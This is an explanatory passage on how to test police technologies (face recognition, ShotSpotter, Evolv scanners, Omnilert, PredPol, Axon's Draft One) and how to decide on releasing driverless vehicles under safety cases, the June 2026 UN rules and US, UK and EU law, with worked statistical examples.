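The software's answer may also influence reviewers. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. They labelled some pairs as the same person or different people and attributed that judgment to a computer or a person. The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before volunteers called them a match, but didn't make volunteers worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones.

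A simple model with invented numbers shows what such a change can do. A reviewer's impression of similarity follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 for different people and 1.5 for the same person, and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A reviewer who accepts anything above 0.75 accepts 23% of false matches and 77% of true ones. If the label "match" lowers that bar to 0.25, the reviewer accepts 40% of false matches and 89% of true ones. The review is then a much weaker safeguard against false matches, even though the reviewer's eyesight and skill haven't changed.

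The University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019) summarises an independent study by Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray, who found significant flaws in how the Metropolitan Police ran its early street trials in London. In the six trials they observed, the system produced 42 usable matches. Operators rejected 16 and accepted 26. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22, only eight of whom had been matched correctly. The operators had therefore accepted at least 14 false matches. The software was much older than today's, so these results are better evidence about the operators than about current false alert rates.

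People and software can still do better together. Phillips and colleagues tested face specialists, students and algorithms on 20 difficult pairs of photographs in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018). Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores gave better results than averaging two examiners' ratings. But the examiners judged the pairs without seeing the algorithm's scores, whereas a police operator sees only faces that the software has already selected.

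### Testing the officer and the software together

A test of the whole process would start with probe images from solved cases in which DNA or other strong evidence had identified the culprit. Testers would run each search on the full database at the normal threshold, once with the culprit's photographs included and once with them removed, so that anyone the second search returned would be the wrong person.

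Supervisors would then mix these searches into operators' ordinary work without saying which were tests. If an operator confirmed a face, an investigator would receive a realistic case file and decide what to do next. The test would stop before anyone contacted the person in the photograph. Testers would record who rejected the match, what further enquiries the investigator requested and whether the investigator decided to make an arrest. A second group of operators could judge the same faces without the software's scores or ranking, to show how much that information influences the decision.

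Multiplying the average error rates of each stage could make the process look safer than it is. Suppose operators accept 30% of false matches and investigators would act on 10% without corroboration. If the errors were independent, 3% of false matches would lead to an arrest. But suppose half of the false matches fool nobody, while operators accept 60% of the other half and investigators would act on 20% of that half. The averages over all false matches are still 30% and 10%, but 6% now lead to an arrest because the same lookalikes fool both operators and investigators. Testers therefore have to follow each false match through the whole process.

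By the rule of three, showing that at most 5% of false matches lead to an arrest would take about 60 test cases without a failure. Testing six demographic groups would take 360 cases, spread over many operators and investigators so that the result doesn't depend on one careful person. That is few compared with the 25,000 searches British police run every month.

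## Testing gunshot detectors, weapon scanners and other police tools

For several police tools, the hardest part of testing is finding out what really happened. An officer can usually check a face recognition alert by stopping the person and finding out who it is, but officers sent to a street corner by a gunshot detector may arrive a few minutes later and find no sign of whether a gun was fired.

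### Gunshot detectors and live-fire tests

The American company SoundThinking says its ShotSpotter system detects and locates outdoor gunfire in under a minute. Microphones on roofs and poles record when a bang reaches them. Sound travels about 330 metres a second in cold air, so if a bang reaches two sensors 0.3 seconds apart, the gun was about 100 metres closer to one than to the other. Each pair of sensors gives a curve of possible positions, and the gun is where the curves cross. Echoes arrive late and would shift the estimated position, so the program finds the largest group of arrival times that fit a single point.

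Software then classifies the sound, and an employee listens to it before deciding whether to alert the police. Human reviewers labelled the recordings used to train the software, usually without evidence from the scene. The software may therefore have learned their mistakes, so its agreement with a human reviewer is weak evidence that a sound was a gunshot.

In a *live-fire test*, police fire real guns at known places and times. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021) describes one in Pittsburgh in December 2018. Officers fired 324 shots from three handguns at nine positions. Counting each three-shot burst as one incident, the system detected all 162 incidents and located 96.9% of them to within 25 metres.

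All the researchers worked for the company, the air was nearly still and the sensors were unusually close together. The shots were fired from only nine places. If buildings and hills determine whether the sensors detect a shot, a perfect score at nine randomly chosen places would still be consistent with failure at up to 28% of places.

An older independent test, reported in *A Field Evaluation of the ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System* (Mazerolle, Frank and colleagues, 1999), produced lower scores. The researchers chose 32 places at random in Redwood City, California, and had blanks fired there over two days in 1997. The system detected 90% of the shotgun rounds, 77% of the pistol rounds and 63% of the assault rifle rounds. The technology has changed a great deal since, but *Exploring Feature Extraction Technique Parameters for Acoustic Gunshot Classification* (2026) still finds very little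 independently verified accuracy data in public. The one field result it quotes, 80%, matches the 1997 trial.

Both tests measured missed gunshots but couldn't measure false alerts, because the testers fired only guns. A stress test would add fireworks, nail guns and backfiring engines at times the reviewers don't know. It could also include other sounds that have caused false alerts. The New Bedford Light's *Only 24% of New Bedford ShotSpotter alerts confirmed as gunshots* (2026) lists a bursting bus tyre, an ambulance driving over something that popped and a thunderstorm among the causes in police records from New Bedford, Massachusetts.

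### When officers find nothing

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, sorted the 940 alerts of June 2023 by what officers found:

| Result at the scene | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed (casings, a victim, video, a witness or a 911 call) | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded (firecrackers, for example) | 47 | 5% |
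| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

Across the months the auditors sampled, between 8% and 20% of alerts were confirmed. Newspapers and politicians have since described the other alerts as false alarms, but the data don't establish that.

SoundThinking (2024) replied that a lack of evidence doesn't prove that nobody fired. A revolver keeps its casings, a shot from a car may leave them inside the car, and some gunmen pick them up. Witnesses may also refuse to talk. But a firework leaves no casings either, so an unconfirmed alert is a missing result, and counting it as an error or a success is a guess. Based on the June figures, gunfire could have caused anywhere from 13% to 95% of alerts.

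To narrow that range, police would need to know *r*, the share of real shootings that leave evidence officers find. About 122/*r* of the alerts were real shootings, which is 26% of the alerts if *r* is one half and 52% if it is one quarter. Police could estimate *r* from shootings that street cameras recorded, by checking how often responding officers found evidence without using the video.

SoundThinking also sent the comptroller recordings of unconfirmed alerts and said even an untrained listener would recognise them as gunshots. Some may well be gunshots, but the company chose which recordings to send. A fairer check would take a random sample of unconfirmed alerts, mix in known gunshots and known fireworks, and play them to experts who don't know which is which.

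The company advertises 97% accuracy, a figure supported by Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which the company commissioned. The audit counts an alert as correct unless a police department reports it as an error. If New York had reported only its 47 unfounded alerts, this method would have given 95% for June, while the comptroller got 13% from the same data. Edgeworth checked whether departments that seldom report errors had inflated the average, and found that they changed it by less than one percentage point. This check compares departments with one another, so it can't detect a habit they all share, such as not reporting alerts where they found nothing.

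Estimates of unreported gunfire have a similar weakness. SoundThinking says that 75% to 80% of shots-fired incidents in New York never lead to a 911 call, and Edgeworth quotes a national figure of 88% from a study based on ShotSpotter data. If researchers count every alert without a 911 call as an unreported shooting, each false alert inflates the estimate and makes the product seem more necessary.

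### A contract score that ignores false alerts

New York's contract requires a score of at least 90%, calculated as

published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In Manhattan in January 2022, ShotSpotter published 102 alerts, missed 18 shootings and dismissed two others. Its score counted every published alert as a correct detection, so it got 102/122, or 84%. Another 100 alerts set off by fireworks would have raised the score to 202/222, or 91%, and the system would have passed. If only 20 of the 102 alerts were for real shootings, the system found 20 of 40 shootings.

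SoundThinking disputes the claim that its contract has no penalties, pointing to the credits it owes when it misses the target. But those credits depend on this formula, so the company owes them for missed shootings and not for false alerts.

By New York's formula, New Bedford's gunshot detection system would score 92%, although it sent alerts for 71% of the shootings it should have detected. From January 2021 to May 2026, the city's police received 791 alerts and could not confirm 620 of them, which leaves 171. (The department gives the confirmed share as 24%, but these counts make it 22%.) The police also counted 241 shootings that the system should have detected. It sent alerts for 171 of these and missed about 70, so its score would be 791/(791 + 70). New Bedford dropped the system in June 2026.

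### Checking alerts against 911 calls

Testers can use one imperfect source to check another. In Durham, North Carolina, police ran ShotSpotter for a year alongside ordinary 911 calls. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (2024) counted 282 confirmed gunshot incidents in the pilot area:

- 26% had only a ShotSpotter alert;
- 34% had both an alert and a 911 call;
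- 40% had only a 911 call.

Callers reported 74% of the incidents, ShotSpotter sent alerts for 60%, and 34% had both. ShotSpotter therefore detected 46% of the incidents that callers reported, and callers reported 57% of those that ShotSpotter detected. Some of the missed shots were probably indoors, where the system isn't meant to work, so 46% may understate its performance. Of the 52 incidents in which someone was wounded or killed, ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26, and callers reported 50 to 911.

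The alerts still had some value. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice, Durham's police collected casings or other evidence another 71 times in incidents with an alert but no 911 call, which almost doubled the total, and made arrests in seven more cases. In New York in June 2023, 33 confirmed incidents had an alert but no 911 call. Officers spent at least 427 hours that month on alerts they couldn't confirm, or about 13 hours for each of those 33 incidents.

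Speed is the other argument for the system. New York's officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 98 seconds faster than calls about outdoor gunfire, and the police point out that callers often hesitate before calling. In Cleveland, police credited responses to alerts with saving 53 lives. All but one of those incidents also led to a 911 call, an average of four minutes later, according to Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland to replace ShotSpotter with Flock Safety*. It is not known how many of the 53 people would have died if police had responded four minutes later.

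Newer evaluations haven't settled how often the alerts are right. CityView's *Duke study casts doubt on effectiveness of ShotSpotter in Fayetteville* reports that at most 24% of alerts without a 911 call could be linked to confirmed gunfire in that North Carolina city. But the Wilson Center for Science and Justice (2025) acknowledges that the researchers' data did not show whether officers had confirmed the shootings that people reported only by phone. If officers also find evidence after only 24% of those calls, the figure reflects the difficulty of finding evidence on dark streets more than the accuracy of the detectors. A fair comparison would need the same outcome data for alerts and phone calls.

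### Walk-through weapon scanners

A weapon scanner is easier to test because a tester can carry a disabled gun or a knife through it and see whether the alarm sounds. Evolv, an American company, sells walk-through scanners meant to detect weapons while people keep their phones and keys in their pockets.

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the Evolv scanner, and the company used a public version of the report in its marketing. BBC News reported in 2022 that a fuller private version contained a worse result, with the scanner missing large knives in 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42%). With so few trials, the true miss rate could be from about 22% to 63%. Even the low end should worry a school buying the scanner to keep knives out.

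New York's police tried the scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. They scanned 2,749 riders, found 12 knives and no guns, and had 118 false alarms. As with face recognition, the error rate depends on the denominator, since false alarms made up 4.3% of scans but 91% of alarms. If police scanned 10,000 riders a day at a station entrance, a false alarm on 4.3% of scans would lead to about 430 needless searches daily.

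Nobody could count the guns the scanner missed, and an ordinary street deployment of face recognition has the same problem with missed matches. Finding no guns could mean that nobody carried one, that the scanner missed some, or that people with guns saw the police and used another entrance. The police could have measured the miss rate by sending plainclothes testers with disabled weapons through in the rush-hour crowd.

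In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, accused Evolv of making deceptive claims about its scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless items. According to the complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. After staff turned up the sensitivity, half of the scans gave a false alarm. Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. The school's experience illustrates the risk of quoting a detection rate from one sensitivity setting and a false alarm rate from another, although the complaint isn't a controlled test.

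### The snack bag in Baltimore County

Other systems look for guns in footage from ordinary security cameras. On 20 October 2025, software from Omnilert flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when he was holding a crumpled bag of Doritos. Police arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched him.

After the software's mistake, the school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal didn't know this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help. Omnilert said the process had worked as intended, since the software is designed to pass possible guns to people for checking. That is a fair description of the software but not of the whole system, because a cancelled alert still led police to hold a boy at gunpoint.

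Testers could have found both problems with simple tests. They could have walked past each camera with replica guns, umbrellas, phones and snack bags, at different hours and distances. They could also have cancelled an alert during a drill and checked that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation.

Guns are so rare at most schools that nearly all alerts from gun-detection software will be false, even if the software is good. Missed guns are much harder to notice than false alerts. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, and the school's Omnilert system did not detect the gun because of where he was in relation to the cameras.

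### Crime prediction and the trouble with arrests

Geolitica, formerly called PredPol, sold software that marked boxes on a map, about 500 feet on each side, where it predicted a certain type of crime during a certain shift. It had better evidence than most police tools. In 2015, Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had founded the company, published two randomised trials, one with police in Los Angeles and the other in Kent, England. The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. In Los Angeles, patrols following its predictions reduced crime by an average of 7.4%.

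Journalists at The Markup later checked 23,631 predictions made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported to the police, a success rate below 0.5%. Plainfield's police had hardly used the predictions, which made the check more reliable, because a patrol that deters a crime makes a correct prediction look wrong.

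The success rate means little until it is compared with chance, and even a tool that passes a statistical test against chance can be useless to a patrol sergeant. Suppose a city has 700 boxes and one relevant crime per shift. A box chosen at random would be right 0.14% of the time. Software with a success rate of 0.4% would have nearly three times the rate from chance, but it would send officers to 250 boxes for each crime it correctly predicted.

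Arrests would be a worse measure than reported crimes, because police mostly make arrests where they patrol. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 drug offences a year, and ordinary patrols lead to arrests for 2% of them. If the software doubles patrols in the first district and the arrest rate there doubles too, police make 40 arrests there and 20 in the second. The arrests then seem to confirm the prediction that the first district has more drug crime, although both have the same amount. If the software is then trained on those arrests, it will send still more officers to the first district.

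Lum and Isaac showed in 2016 how this could happen, using drug arrest records from Oakland, California, and a published version of PredPol's algorithm. Health surveys suggested that drug use was spread across the city, but the algorithm repeatedly selected the mostly Black and poor districts where police had already made arrests. PredPol said it used crime reports and left out drug offences. Using crime reports avoids much of the problem for burglary, which victims usually report themselves, although people in some neighbourhoods are less likely to call the police.

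### Report-writing software

Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, sells Draft One, which turns a camera's audio into a draft report for the officer to correct. The recording is an unusually good reference for testing, because a tester can replay it and check the draft line by line. However, the officer may have seen or smelled something that nobody mentioned aloud, and the audio can't confirm those details.

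In the best-known controlled trial of software that drafts police reports, Adams and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned reports at a medium-sized American police department to be written with or without the software. They found that it saved no time. They did not report how often the drafts contained errors.

In Heber City, Utah, where police were trying out AI software that drafts police reports, one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background. Any officer would delete that, but other errors are more dangerous. When prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused AI-drafted reports in 2024, they described a draft that had named an officer who wasn't at the scene.

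A test of errors would compare a random sample of drafts with the recordings, count invented facts, omissions and words given to the wrong speaker, and then count how many of these errors the officers corrected. In a hypothetical department that files 50,000 reports a year, if one draft in 50 contained an invented fact and officers caught 80% of them, 200 filed reports a year would still contain one. Axon offers an option that plants obvious nonsense in drafts to make sure officers read them, but an officer who catches it could still miss a plausible error, such as a wrong name.

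The test also requires the original draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep it, so nobody could later tell which sentences the software had written. California has since passed a law requiring police to keep the original draft.

| Tool | Source of truth | Main condition the evidence leaves out | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
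| Gunshot detector | Test shots; casings, video and 911 calls | Planned fireworks and other loud bangs | Durham's comparison of alerts with 911 calls |
| Walk-through scanner | Testers carrying known weapons | Misses in a rush-hour crowd | New York subway trial; 24 walk-throughs with knives |
| Camera gun detector | Staged walks with replica guns and harmless objects | Each school's camera angles and chain of messages | Single incidents in Maryland and Tennessee |
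| Crime prediction | Crimes that victims report, in places without extra patrols | Crimes that nobody reports | Los Angeles and Kent trials; Plainfield check |
| Report-writing software | The body camera recording | Errors that officers fail to correct | A randomised trial of speed |

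## Deciding on release

By the end of testing, the people who approve a release may have a simulated crash rate, 70 track runs, a few million supervised miles and a list of repaired faults. None of these shows by itself that the system is safe enough. Somebody has to combine them into an argument that it is, and somebody else has to look for flaws in that argument.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, which the writers divide into smaller claims until test results or analysis can support each one directly. It also explains why the evidence supports the claim. This explanation is often the weakest part, because a company can have excellent evidence for something slightly different from what it claims.

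UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle has to cover. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the company must either address or give a reason for not addressing, but it sets no pass marks or minimum mileage. An assessor who is independent of the developers then checks the safety case. The company also needs *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with limits, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If an indicator crosses its limit in service, part of the safety case is wrong and the company has to revise it.

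Suppose a taxi company claims that its service is acceptably safe on the surface streets of one city at up to 45 mph. One of the smaller claims is that, with 95% confidence, a car illegally passes at most one in 1,000 of the stopped school buses it meets. (The figures are invented.)

| Supporting claim | Company's evidence | Reviewer's attack |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a stopped bus | 4,000 recorded encounters with no misses | How many of them were from a side street, or with the stop arm hidden? |
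| The car waits until the bus's signals go off | 3,000 closed-loop simulations with no failures | The simulated bus pulled in its arm after ten seconds, but a real one can wait for a minute |
| Remote staff don't send the car past the bus | Training records for all 40 assistants | Training records aren't an error rate. How many assistants answer correctly when shown real buses? |
| The company will notice failures in service | A program searches the driving logs for illegal passes | If the program relies on the car's own software to recognise buses, it misses the same ones |

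If the 3,000 simulations are independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate, which is just low enough to support the claim. But if engineers made them by varying 30 recorded encounters, the independent evidence may be closer to 30 trials, with an upper limit of 10%. The reviewer can also challenge the claim itself, because a fleet that meets 2,000 stopped buses a week could pass two of them every week and still satisfy it.

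A safety case can fail badly when its writers assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe. They had left about 40% of the hazards open. A company whose driverless cars have driven millions of miles safely could easily make the same assumption.

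### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved rules that make the safety case the basis for approving driverless vehicles. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for this. The United States, Canada and China voted for the second version, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

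Neither version binds manufacturers yet. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives members of the 1958 agreement six months from 30 July to object. Regulation 185 fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 members, meaning at least 13, do so. The countries that voted in June were unanimous, so the regulation will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027. The estimate of about one month in UN News doesn't fit this timetable. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members of the 1998 agreement have to start their own process for adopting the rules, but they can decline by giving written reasons.

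The law firm summary Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the main duties in the draft:

- *Safety management.* The manufacturer needs procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life, with internal and external audits.
- *Safety case.* It has to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable within the stated operating limits.
- *Credible tests.* It has to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show how far each simulator can be trusted.
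- *Monitoring in service.* It has to investigate and report safety-related events, and use them to update its list of hazards. Each vehicle records data for this purpose.

The authorities can ask for demonstrations or more tests. A proposal from May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require the manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision that happens during its road tests. If the driving system helped cause the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause.

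The rules also set out how a car must behave. In the draft, a car had to stay still after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directed it to move. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco would have broken that rule. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' trade group, objected that help can take a long time to arrive in some places.

### Why the rules contain few fixed tests

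According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

The argument for using a safety case instead of a fixed list of tests is that a fixed list covers few situations, and developers can tune their software to pass it. A taxi in Phoenix and a truck on a Norwegian mountain road also need different tests. A safety case requires the company to look for the hazards of its own system, including ones no regulator has thought of.

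The main objection is that nobody can say when a company has done enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the global rules but complained that the standard of a "competent and careful human driver" has no objective measure. It also argued that rules about a company's internal processes don't guarantee a minimum level of safety, and that outside reviewers only add their own judgement. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer group, agrees that the standard needs measurable criteria but wants more independent review, because without it the safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides what is safe enough.

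Proposed guidance would require manufacturers to explain how they apply the driver standard but would not treat any one approach as better than the others, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Two companies could therefore use model drivers with different reaction times if the authorities accepted both explanations. The guidance is due for adoption in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 probably takes effect. In September 2026, Britain pointed out that some requirements have no matching instructions for assessing them, according to the document list from GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

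A short list of fixed tests would answer part of the objection without replacing the safety case. Regulators could require every car to wait for a stopped school bus and to stay still with a dummy under its bumper. A car that failed would not be approved, but a pass would be only one piece of evidence. Some authorities are already going further than the UN text. European Union law sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. China's representative told the UN working group that the country is preparing a more detailed national rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

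### The United States and Britain

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal safety standards cover things like brakes and mirrors, but no federal standard yet measures how well the software drives. NHTSA doesn't approve a vehicle before sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards.

NHTSA now plans to add driving tests. OMB, the White House budget office, lists a future rule under which NHTSA would identify the skills a driverless car needs and test them in ways that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends. *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), by the law firm Hunton, describes a three-year, $5 million consortium that will gather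 data for such standards. Hunton calls the consortium the industry's chance to define the standards itself, so outsiders have reason to watch how it chooses the tests.

Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew its proposal for AV STEP on 26 June 2026, two days after the UN vote. AV STEP would have been a voluntary programme for evaluating driverless vehicles and one route to outside review. The agency is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may cover safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

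The closest thing to federal approval before release is an exemption from federal vehicle standards. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, needed one because its vehicle doesn't meet parts of eight standards. In July 2026 NHTSA let it deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). The agency can issue and update "Operational Authorizations" as the technology develops. It doesn't have this control over a company like Waymo, which adds its equipment to cars that already meet the standards.

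States control access to their roads. A 2025 Texas law requires driverless operators to have state authorisation. California requires permits and can act quickly. In 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the collision. A federal defect investigation is usually much slower. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace much of the state-by-state system. Consumer Reports wants states and cities to keep their powers, since local officials deal with the cars around schools and emergency crews.

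Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a vehicle can legally drive itself. A named company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a taxi service with nobody at the wheel also needs a licensed operator. Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and it is a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information. If the Act had applied to Cruise, the company could have been prosecuted for its incomplete account of the San Francisco collision.

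But much of the Act still depends on detailed regulations that ministers have not finished. In July, Gardner (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths, listed vehicle approval, operator licensing and monitoring of vehicles in use among the areas that still needed them. Gardner expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements.

### What the law requires police to test

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed testing duties for police tools, but most of these duties don't apply yet. It classes the kind of face recognition searches police run as high-risk. Before a system for these searches goes on sale, its supplier must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance, state its accuracy, check its data for bias and design it for human oversight. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police.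 The Act leaves the level of performance a system must reach to the supplier and to technical standards.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act's restrictions on live face recognition in public have applied since February 2025. Police may use it only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, and normally need permission from a court or independent authority for each use. Gunshot detectors and software that predicts where crimes will happen aren't named on the high-risk list, so the Act may require no tests of them.

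In the United States, Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. AI counts as *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use in ways that reflect real conditions, assess their effects, train their operators and keep monitoring them. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using any system that fell short.

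An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer has to justify the waiver in writing, review it every year and report it to OMB. Waivers make sense in an emergency, but the agency that wants to use the tool also decides whether to grant one. An agency could also try to avoid the requirements by arguing that a face match is only a lead, not a principal basis for an arrest.

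The memorandum doesn't bind local police, who arrested both Robert Williams and Robert Dillon. Washington State requires its agencies to test face recognition in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects, but many other states have no such rule.

In Britain, equality law comes closest to imposing a legal duty to test. In 2020, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not taken reasonable steps to check whether its live face recognition system was biased by race or sex. A force that does no testing is therefore open to challenge, but the court didn't say how large a test should be or what result would pass. A government consultation on a new legal framework ended in February 2026, according to POST, but police use is expanding before the framework is in place. By March, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were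 using live face recognition, and the Home Office had announced 40 new vans to extend it to the rest.

### A working procedure

Because the law leaves much of the release decision open, a company or police force needs its own rules for making it. It should write them before the test results are in, when nobody knows which rule will delay the release.

The person who signs the release approval should not be responsible for the launch date. At a taxi company, this person could be the chief safety officer. In a police force, it could be a chief officer advised by an independent scientist. The approval should cover one software version, its settings and its operating limits, and should include the reviewer's unresolved objections as an attachment.

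| | Driverless taxi | Police face search |
|---|---|---|
| Results that block release | A repeatable failure that could kill or seriously injure; an upper confidence limit above the pass mark; an untested condition within the operating limits | An upper confidence limit on false matches above the pass mark in any demographic group; tests on clear photographs when officers will use CCTV; no measured error rate for operators |
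| Changes that require new tests | New software, sensors, city, speed range or weather; new questions for remote staff | A new algorithm or match threshold; a much larger database; a new source of probe images |
| Events that halt use | A car moves with a person beneath it; a car passes a stopped bus with children nearby; an indicator crosses its limit; monitoring fails | An arrest based on an uncorroborated match; an indicator crosses its limit; an audit finds searches without records |

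*Retesting after updates.* Companies would like to repeat only the tests that an update could affect, but they may guess wrong about which those are. Waymo's school bus fault came from a change to predictions that undermined an older safeguard. A company can afford to rerun every stored scenario in simulation, so it only has to choose which track and road tests to repeat. It can then release the update to 1% of the fleet. If the whole fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses a week, the updated cars meet about 20. A fault that makes them pass half of the buses would show up within days, but one that appears once in 100 encounters would take about five weeks on average.

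The UN groups have not settled which updates should need new approval. The Netherlands has proposed certifying how a manufacturer manages its AI, so that the authority would not have to reapprove the model after each update. That would make frequent repairs easier, but the authority would depend on the company to notice when a small change has a large effect.

*Halting on a rate.* Suppose the limit is one illegal pass in 1,000 encounters. A fleet at the limit with 2,000 encounters a week would average two illegal passes a week. A rule that halts use at six illegal passes in a week would stop that fleet by chance about once in 60 weeks. If an update made illegal passes ten times as common, the rule would almost certainly stop the fleet in the first week. If the update only doubled them, the rule would take nearly five weeks on average to stop the fleet, so the company should also check monthly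 totals.

Near misses can give an earlier warning than crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission reported in October 2026 that the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883. In other words, when one crash was paired with one normal drive, the crash was rated more dangerous 88% of the time. But this measure would not detect a car that passes a school bus with plenty of room, so the company needs an indicator for that too.

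A halt can be partial. The company can return to the previous software version or keep its cars away from schools at certain hours, and a police force can shrink its watchlist. Stopping every taxi in place would block the streets, so the company also has to rehearse the halt. A police force also has to schedule new trials with planted volunteers, because missed matches will never trigger a halt.

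### Who can say no

| | Driverless taxis | Police face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The company decides, but some states require a permit; states can suspend permits and NHTSA can order a recall | The police department usually decides; courts, legislatures and city councils can restrict it |
| Britain | Ministers authorise vehicles and can suspend them, once the 2024 Act is fully in operation | Chief constables decide; the data protection regulator or a court can intervene |
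| European Union | A vehicle approval authority decides before sale | The supplier has to show compliance from December 2027; a court or independent authority normally approves each live use |

Outside the EU, the organisation that wants to use a police tool usually decides whether it is ready. A driverless taxi company has the same conflict of interest, but an outside authority can often take away its permission to operate. When British police chiefs found in 2024 that a higher match threshold had cut the number of leads, they could lower it again without asking a regulator. Essex Police likewise chose to pause live face recognition after the Cambridge study, and later to resume it at the same threshold.

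Police sometimes need to act quickly, and a chief constable knows more about local crime than a regulator does. That supports letting the chief decide where to send a van or whom to search for. It is a weaker reason to let the chief decide what error rate is acceptable, because the people the software wrongly matches have no say in that decision. A regulator could set the maximum error rate, require an independent test, and leave decisions about each deployment to the police.
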